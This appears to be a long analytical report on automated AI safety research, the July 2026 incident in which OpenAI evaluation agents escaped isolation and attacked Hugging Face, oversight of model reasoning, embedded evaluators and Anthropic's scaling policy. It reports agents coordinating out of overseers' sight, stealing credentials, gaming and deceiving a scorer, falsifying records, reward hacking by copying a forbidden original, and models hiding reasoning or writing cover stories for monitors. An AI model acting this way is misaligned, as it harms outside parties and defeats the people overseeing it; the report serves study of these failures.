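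One part of the study comes closer to the bootstrapping plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Achieving this with about 2,400 training examples is impressive, but Sonnet had been optimizing for that same audit, so the score is weaker evidence of the model's behaviour elsewhere than a fresh test would be. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the gains in their study survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a production model would normally need.

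The paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues later dropped "reliably" and added "well-characterized", which fits their evidence better. Their agents worked on failures that people had already named and built tests for.

### The same model without a score to raise

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents running Opus 4.8 answer, from scratch, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

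The authors rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were close to the original authors'. But they tested the ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

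The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. On this evidence, AI is better at spotting poor research than at repairing it. A laboratory could still use AI reviews to discard much of the bad work.

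Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who lead the project with others, are also known for arguing that AI's effects will come slowly. But they published the reviews and much of the agents' work. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, also went wrong in nearly all the same ways. A better objection is that companies have released stronger models since. The two rejections also don't rule out Hobbhahn's expectation, in *What's the short timeline plan?*, that AI in 2026 would "sometimes" do research that a top conference would accept.

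Since both studies used Opus 4.8, the difference in results probably comes mainly from the tasks. Chen's agents always had a score to improve and could try again within the hour, while Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach. Alignment research includes both kinds of work, so success on tasks like Chen's does not show that AI can do tasks like Kirgis's.

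### What people can check cheaply

Some results can be checked without trusting whoever produced them. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and the proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That is too long for anyone to read, but people mainly need to check that the theorem at the top is stated correctly. Alignment researchers have no agreed way to state "this model is safe" as a theorem, so they can't do the same check.

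Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like proofs and code crisp, because experts agree on what success looks like. Much of alignment research is fuzzy, and human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an aether, and abandoned the idea only after decades of experiments and a new theory. Researchers can't correct a safety assessment that way if the first clear sign of error is a catastrophe.

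Training on a benchmark for sycophancy and measuring the improvement is much easier than judging whether the benchmark reflects how a far more capable model will act when it could misbehave without being caught. Combining evidence from several tests is also hard. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000. But if there is also a 5% chance that the model can recognize tests and behave well whenever it takes one, its chance of passing all five is about 1 in 20. An assessment that assumed independence would then be wrong by a factor of about 5,000, even if every individual result were correct.

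Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI, even if it isn't scheming. Developers train AI to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Copies of one model share blind spots. AI mistakes can also be strange. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, though they don't think either is ready. One is to train AI on work that people can check and hope the good habits carry over to work they can't. The other, called scalable oversight, is to break hard judgements into smaller ones that people can make.

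Capability research may speed up first, mainly because it gets easier feedback. A developer can train a model, test it, and know within hours or days whether it got better at coding. Chen and colleagues worry that the more serious alignment failures will appear only when a model works for days at a time. If each of their 150 attempts had needed a three-day test instead of half an hour of training, five agents working in parallel would have taken 90 days, half of a six-month takeoff, to work on a single known failure.

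The disadvantage is partial. Capability research also involves open-ended choices, which the agents in Kirgis's study handled poorly, and some safety work, such as repairing software flaws, is easy to check. But a company can make a great deal of progress on capability using only the measurable part of the work, while a safety assessment is incomplete without the part that nobody can measure. This is a reason to slow capability research when safety research falls behind, and one reason for proposals to delay using new models for research.

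### How much research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

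These figures are hard to check from outside, and it isn't clear what they measure. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. According to Goldstein, its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. That increase and the staff's own productivity estimates are both far above METR's figure for actual progress.

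The share of the work Claude does also doesn't determine how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If it also helped people with the other 74%, the speed-up could be far larger. OpenAI's target is similarly ambiguous, because a loose definition of "automated AI researcher" could include Kirgis's agents, while a strict one could require a system that no company will have by 2028.

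None of the headline figures separates safety research from capability research, which is the comparison the takeoff plan most needs. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research has called on the government to get reports on how much of the AI development process companies have automated. Such reports would be more useful if companies counted safety research separately and let outsiders check a sample of the ratings.

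### Does the plan amount to handing over power?

Critics call planning to let AI take charge "handoverism". The dispute intensified on 25 November 2026, when Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view it said was common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. In a reply the same day, printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Dario Amodei called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and said the case against autocracy applies to it word for word.

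Amodei distinguishes governing from doing particular tasks, such as designing a drug or writing software. As for tasks, he doesn't think Claude could safely build one frontier model after another unless people really supervised and understood the work. He considers AI extremely useful for alignment research but urges care because people "may not be able to trust the work" it does. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty, and Amodei doesn't say how he would resolve it.

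Other leaders also reject a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says society should not accept one, and Altman wants people to have "the agency over the future". Dean Ball of OpenAI calls handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, though he says not everyone there thinks it is good. Leike has disavowed the idea. Amodei accuses some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. He has reason to be suspicious, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic and is also trying to automate AI research.

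Mowshowitz confirms that Amodei's reply matches his earlier public statements, but thinks the companies have no better plan than a handover, only the hope that people and wiser AI will work something out along the way. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such systems at all, which nobody has voted on.

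Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sound for most work, since an AI that designs a cancer drug doesn't rule anyone. It is weakest for alignment research, which determines the goals of later systems and whose instructions they follow. In the late stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, AI proposes the research and increasingly writes the safety assessments, while people act like a funding body reading grant reports. People could still refuse to deploy the next model, but if they can't follow the reasoning and a rival is two months behind, they will probably approve it. The AI will then in effect have made the decision, even though nobody chose to hand over control.

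The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can keep control if trustworthy AI monitors other AI systems and stays more capable than any misaligned one. According to Mowshowitz, he believes the current path instead leads to a rapid loss of control. His approach would require a cap on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

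## Oversight of AI agents: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI only helps if people act on its warnings. Oversight requires developers to see what their AI systems do, outsiders to see what the developers do, and someone to be able to stop a system or company that becomes dangerous. An incident at OpenAI tested all of this in July 2026, when agents in an internal evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers.

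### The attack

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full abilities, so it switched off the filters that normally block such work and relied on isolation instead. The isolation was meant to stop the agents from reaching the internet or communicating with each other.

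Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 2026 that 198 of them, or 22%, have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6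 Sol, a publicly available model, with reduced safeguards.

The agents also organized themselves. One sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents that were low on budget, persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but teach the group something.

By the end, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

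The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, which is also how Fortune (2026) explained the attack in July. Wijk and colleagues think the answers mattered less. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the code that counts as proof of success. But they expected the scorer to also check the record of their work, and to fail them for getting the code the wrong way. The researchers infer that the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never set up that second check.

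If the agents were only trying to get answers, OpenAI could mostly fix the problem by keeping answers out of reach. If they were trying to fool the scorer, a stricter scorer would give the next agents more reason to do the same. In their written reasoning, agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help their "peers". The researchers saw agents try to deceive the automated scorer but not people, and OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to mislead human reviewers.

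### How long it took people to understand

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents | 69 |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through the shared service; around then, a team at OpenAI notices forbidden access and messages | 55 |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the ExploitGym agents; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 23 |
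| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the shared service | 15 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations after repairs | 13 |
| 11 July | The break-in at Hugging Face begins | 9 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it, without knowing who was responsible | 4 |
| 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems and set off another alert | 1 |
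| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 0 |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It had taken nine days from the start of the break-in to recognize the agents as its own, partly with Hugging Face's help. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The first detailed explanation of what the agents were after came on 26 August, 46 days after the break-in began.

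Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signals and failed to act on others. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using a service as an improvised message board. A week later they found a serious compromise, repaired the service and restarted the evaluations. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the communication between agents was. People at OpenAI had therefore seen enough to stop the evaluations permanently before the attack, but they treated the problem as a software fault.

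The delay from the first sighting in May was 55 days, which would be almost a third of a six-month takeoff.

OpenAI did not stop the attack either. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and many of their runs had already ended the day before, for reasons the outside researchers could not establish. After 20 July OpenAI moved quickly to block the evaluation. But a company can't be sure it has stopped a model unless it knows everywhere the model is running. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of experimental models had been shut down by 23 July, then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

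### The safeguards OpenAI relied on, and what it changed

OpenAI had assumed that the isolation would hold, that the shared service was safe to leave inside it, and that alerts would lead staff to intervene. The barriers also depended on each other, because agents that controlled the shared service could use it to bypass the network restrictions. Layered protection of model weights can fail the same way.

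OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had used them mainly on agents that write code for its staff, and much less on research work such as this evaluation. OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards for the evaluation, which therefore ran largely without its most informative safeguard as well.

The company has since made several changes:

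- High-risk agents run in stronger isolation behind two separate network barriers, and they may not reach the internet even indirectly.
- Monitors now cover the training and evaluation of frontier models. OpenAI wants them to cover every model connected to tools.
- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
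- A new protocol is to specify who can decide to stop an experiment.

OpenAI is still building some of the rest, including a way to halt an evaluation everywhere at once and an automatic shutdown if nobody responds to the alert. It also stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack, and paused some other training.

OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring methods knowing what had happened, so catching this incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different one. And in June OpenAI had an alert but didn't stop the run. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly, because it makes pausing the default. It will be expensive if false alarms are common. Suppose 20,000 agents run each day and the monitors wrongly raise a severe alert for one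 in a thousand. Staff would then get 20 false alarms a day, each of which could interrupt research unnecessarily, and would soon want a higher threshold.

OpenAI also found, in preliminary experiments, that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. That would reduce 700 attackers to seven only if agents acted independently, which they did not. One agent started the main message board, and over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using it for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

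### Whether it was an isolated case

Axios reported in August that every major AI laboratory had disclosed cyber incidents. That month, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

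The scale of the attack on Hugging Face still appears unusual. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorization. But OpenAI regards cheating for a better score as a problem in all current frontier models. When it reviewed the experimental model's training, it found that such behaviour had increased as training went on. In some cases the training had rewarded it. One agent that had to reproduce a program it wasn't allowed to see got hold of the original, handed in an exact copy and received a good score.

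### Reading a model's reasoning

Nearly everything people know about the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning, where they described their deceptions quite openly. Some worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, and at least 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small false entries, but the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Hobbhahn's plan for short timelines depends on models continuing to reason this openly.

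The researchers aren't sure why the agents didn't disguise their reasoning. They suggest one possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train on it. A model rewarded only for results gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent, but a model penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI now plans to discourage misbehaviour more consistently during training. This is sensible, but if the penalties depended on the models' written reasoning, OpenAI could weaken its best way of monitoring them.

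This safeguard already shows signs of weakening. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that models are reaching complex conclusions while showing less of their work. According to her sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A model could do this in readable English, so developers could lose the safeguard without adopting the unreadable reasoning described in *AI 2027*. The sources are anonymous, and the July records mostly show the opposite, but those records come from older models.

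Even honest reasoning is hard to use when there is this much of it. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. At one million tokens each, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years full-time. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

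The researchers say their AI analysts are often unreliable and think they may have given too charitable a picture of the attackers. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless description. The AI analyst didn't point out that the change was malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have made too much of it, partly because the message board, meaning the other attackers, had approved. The researchers found no clear lies by their analysts, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed one.

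### Outsiders inside the laboratory

OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation and could redact anything that wasn't already public. The researchers had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had responded, so the public has only OpenAI's own account of those matters. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including of the root causes, could take weeks or months.

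This one was planned for two days on OpenAI's premises but took six, because OpenAI invited the researchers back twice. It also gave them far more data, and they revised their report substantially as a result. Until the third visit, they had thought the name of the most important organizing agent referred to a phase of a project. They say OpenAI was very forthcoming and call the exercise an "excellent precedent".

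Outside evaluators have traditionally tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The main model involved was never going to be released, so a pre-release test would not have included it. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, but its argument doesn't depend on who does it.

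Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such embedded evaluators on 12 September, and OpenAI promised something similar. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a team of six with company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.

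However, METR's team doesn't automatically see customer data, legally protected communications or the design of the models, and Anthropic can demand redactions in such areas. If METR considers the redactions excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, and evaluators at the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

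Some security specialists welcomed the arrangement, while others doubted that it was big enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The OpenAI investigation partly supports this, since three people needed many unreliable AI agents to study five days of one evaluation. Anthropic's team has much more time, but it has to cover a whole company.

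Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report on the grounds that the material could help other developers go faster. This reason is broader than the exceptions described in October. The study may have followed different rules, since its eleven weeks of analysis must have begun before the new access did. But if Anthropic applies the same standard to reports by embedded evaluators, outsiders will learn much less from them.

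Independence is also a matter of degree. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It has raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need a laboratory's money, though it does need the laboratories' cooperation. Wijk and colleagues admit that while editing their report they kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

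Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks and concedes, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can inspect and publish its findings, but the published terms give it no power to stop a training run. Giving it that power would take a law or a company willing to bind itself.

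### Models that stay inside

Mills reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources told her the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

Other sources support parts of this. OpenAI has documented that an unreleased model escaped its controls, and Axios reports that Altman has described the company's unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment". The claim that the newest models can't be controlled is harder to check. Two dozen people are enough to show that the fear is real inside the companies, but they may be unusually worried, and many may be describing the same few tests. Neither company denied the report in the replies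 Mills prints. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

One proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and it would leave outsiders with even less to examine. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic already makes heavy internal use of an unreleased model known only as Model 2.

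### The case that oversight is improving

A more hopeful reading is that the growing number of disclosures is a sign that companies are looking harder. People discovered this attack before it did serious harm, and OpenAI published the details within weeks, so the whole industry could learn from them. Aviation became safe partly by investigating accidents and near misses in this way.

The number of disclosures can't settle the question, because it depends on both how often agents misbehave and how much of that misbehavior people find. Suppose agents cause 10 incidents one year and developers find 20% of them, then agents cause 20 the next year and developers find half. Detection has improved and disclosures have risen from 2 to 10, but undiscovered incidents have also risen, from 8 to 10.

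The response after July supports the hopeful reading. OpenAI had extended its monitors to training and evaluations by 26 August, 37 days after it learned what its agents had done. Anthropic gave METR access 33 days after promising it. These measures took weeks, while the highest level of security takes years, so there would be time for more of them even if superintelligence arrived in 2027. But nobody can estimate how long it would take to develop a replacement for readable reasoning if models stopped providing it.

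The attack is poor evidence that oversight works. Hugging Face discovered and stopped it after OpenAI had missed its chances to prevent it. The damage also stayed limited largely because the agents were looking for clues about a test. They had administrator-level access to part of another company's systems for about two days, and agents with the same access and a more harmful aim could have done much more damage in that time.

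A fairer test would be how long it takes in the next incident of this kind to stop the agents after the first sign of trouble. In the July incident it took about 48 days, from the warnings in late May until Hugging Face shut the agents out, even though OpenAI interrupted the evaluations once in that time.

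## A promise to pause alone: Anthropic's safety policy from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop work on its next model whenever its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did. Such a pause can lose a company its lead, whereas stopping one evaluation does it little harm. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level matched a degree of dangerous capability with the safeguards it required. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. ASL-3 applied to models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves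 and survive on their own.

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the safety requirements for the next level. Scaling included improving algorithms as well as adding computing power, so a pause in scaling also ruled out training on the same number of chips with better algorithms.

The tests were supposed to give early warning. Anthropic would run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, and would set them to trigger at about a sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would reach the trigger point just after one test and have four times that effective compute by the next, which would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. If the safeguards weren't ready when a test triggered, Anthropic would pause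 training and investigate. Training would resume only once the safeguards were in place, unless the test turned out to be too cautious.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and said that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

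Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, described the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company kept the commitment through several revisions but loosened some of the rules around it. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing couldn't support such precise figures, and went from testing every three months to every six. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

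### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, but those circumstances now depend on its competitors.

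| Situation, if Anthropic's safeguards fall short | Promise in 2023 | Promise in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close to a comparable model | Pause until they are ready | Delay until they are ready or the lead is no longer significant |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause until they are ready | Delay until they match the competitors' |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | None |

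The policy does not cover a close race against a careless competitor, where a pause would hurt Anthropic the most. The other two cases require clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. It is especially likely to lack that information while companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

The new policy also adds some obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the danger from other companies' models, it must explain that reasoning, and if the argument is a major part of the justification, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The policy therefore allows an excuse that Anthropic rejected in 2023, but at least requires the company to use it openly.

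Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In the 8 July version, it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the clauses don't cover, but the clauses are unchanged.

These clauses apply only once Anthropic has, or is close to having, a "highly capable" model. Under the July definition, one way to meet that standard is for AI progress to reach double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research, and be likely to accelerate further. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier pace, but it is uncertain enough that the true figure could be double or more. The clauses may therefore apply very soon, if they don't already.

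### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act (Anthropic, 2026). But the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended.

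This explains why the policy did little to persuade others. It is a weaker reason to drop the promise, because a company can decide to pause when in doubt. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in ambiguous cases, which was manageable at ASL-3. It expected the safeguards at higher levels to be far more burdensome.

Anthropic gave RAND's security level 5 as an example of a safeguard that one company may be unable to build alone. If a future version of the policy had required that level, and the SL5 Task Force met its target, a pause beginning in February 2026 would have lasted until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic could have defined the policy's higher levels to be easy to meet, but says this would have undermined its purpose.

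Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. According to Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The policy describes a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

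### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a similar problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team i has a random capability cᵢ between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest cᵢ − sᵢ wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability sᵢ.

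A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 each considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, A and B, both know that A is ahead by 0.25, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, B can overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.35, which is worth almost 0.35 to B. Letting A win is worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 to B, so B cuts its safety and overtakes A.

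If A chooses 0.5 instead, B would have to go below 0.25 to win, and letting A win is also worth 0.25. B then has nothing to gain by overtaking. The highest level A can choose without losing the race is therefore 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. For a lead of Δ, the general rule is:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Doubling the lead makes the leader safer by the same amount as halving the enmity. In either case, the leader would like to be more careful but would lose if it were.

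Safety also depends on the number of teams and what they know. The figures here assume μ = 1 and e = 1. If no team knows any capability, not even its own, each chooses s = μ/(ne), which is 0.5 for two teams and 0.2 for five. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses s = c/(ne − e + 1), and the winner's average safety with two teams falls to 1/3. If all capabilities are public, the average lead is 1/(n + 1), so the winner's average safety is again 1/3 with two teams and falls to 1/6 with five.

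Knowledge of capability raises the chance of disaster in a race between two teams from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows the race is close also knows how much it could gain from a small cut in safety. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information generally increases the danger, though in this example it is no worse for a team to learn its rival's capability than to learn its own.

More teams usually mean more danger too. But when teams know only their own capability and enmity is below about 0.14, adding a third team to this example slightly reduces the danger. The best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more safety precautions.

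The finding about information is awkward for Anthropic's new clauses, which depend on good evidence about competitors' progress. But the teams in the model learn only about capability. The model leaves out the possibility that teams might be able to agree not to cut safeguards if they could also verify each other's.

### What a lead can pay for

Amodei estimates that American companies are a few months apart and that American and Chinese models are 6 to 12 months apart, which leaves little time for a pause. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence, although they have much less computing power. These estimates come from a company that wants strict export controls and argues against pausing alone, and a small lead supports both arguments. Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap between unreleased models.

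In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that "even an extra year or two" for alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If an American company's lead is "a few months" and that means three, pausing for its whole lead would give it between an eighth and a quarter of that time. If all the American companies slowed together, their lead over China would give them between a quarter and all of that time.

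The table puts these figures into the racing model to show roughly how much they matter. It gives the chance of disaster when the leader is as careful as it can be without losing, assuming that full safety takes 12 or 24 months of work, that everyone knows who is ahead, and that each month of safety work reduces the risk by the same amount.

| Lead | 12 months of work, e = 1 | 12 months of work, e = 0.5 | 24 months of work, e = 1 | 24 months of work, e = 0.5 |
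|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 50% | 88% | 75% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The table shows why a company with a three-month lead can sincerely want to be careful and still take large risks. Its figures are not forecasts, because nobody knows how much work full safety would take or whether it is possible, and the first months of work may remove much more risk than the last ones.

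A company can use its lead to slow down instead of stopping completely. Slowing its progress by 20% would use up a three-month lead in 15 months. The company would gain the same amount of safety work, spread over a longer period, and could study newer models along the way. Either way, it can use the lead only once. Anthropic's latest training delay, of at least six weeks, would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

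The model also assumes that teams gain nothing from being careful except a lower chance of disaster. Amodei disagrees, arguing in his "Race to the Top" theory that responsible practices attract employees and customers, so competitors copy them. In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

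There is some evidence for this. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. But publishing a framework is easy compared with stopping work on a model. Amodei also admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field.

### OpenAI's conditional clauses

The most generous clause of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

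In the racing model, such a promise would remove one team from the race and bring its enmity close to zero. But OpenAI decides whether a competitor is careful enough, and close enough to AGI, for the promise to apply. When two companies are only a few months apart, each can believe it is ahead, and then neither has to help the other. Several of the forecasts above give even odds or better of something like AGI within two years, yet OpenAI is still competing.

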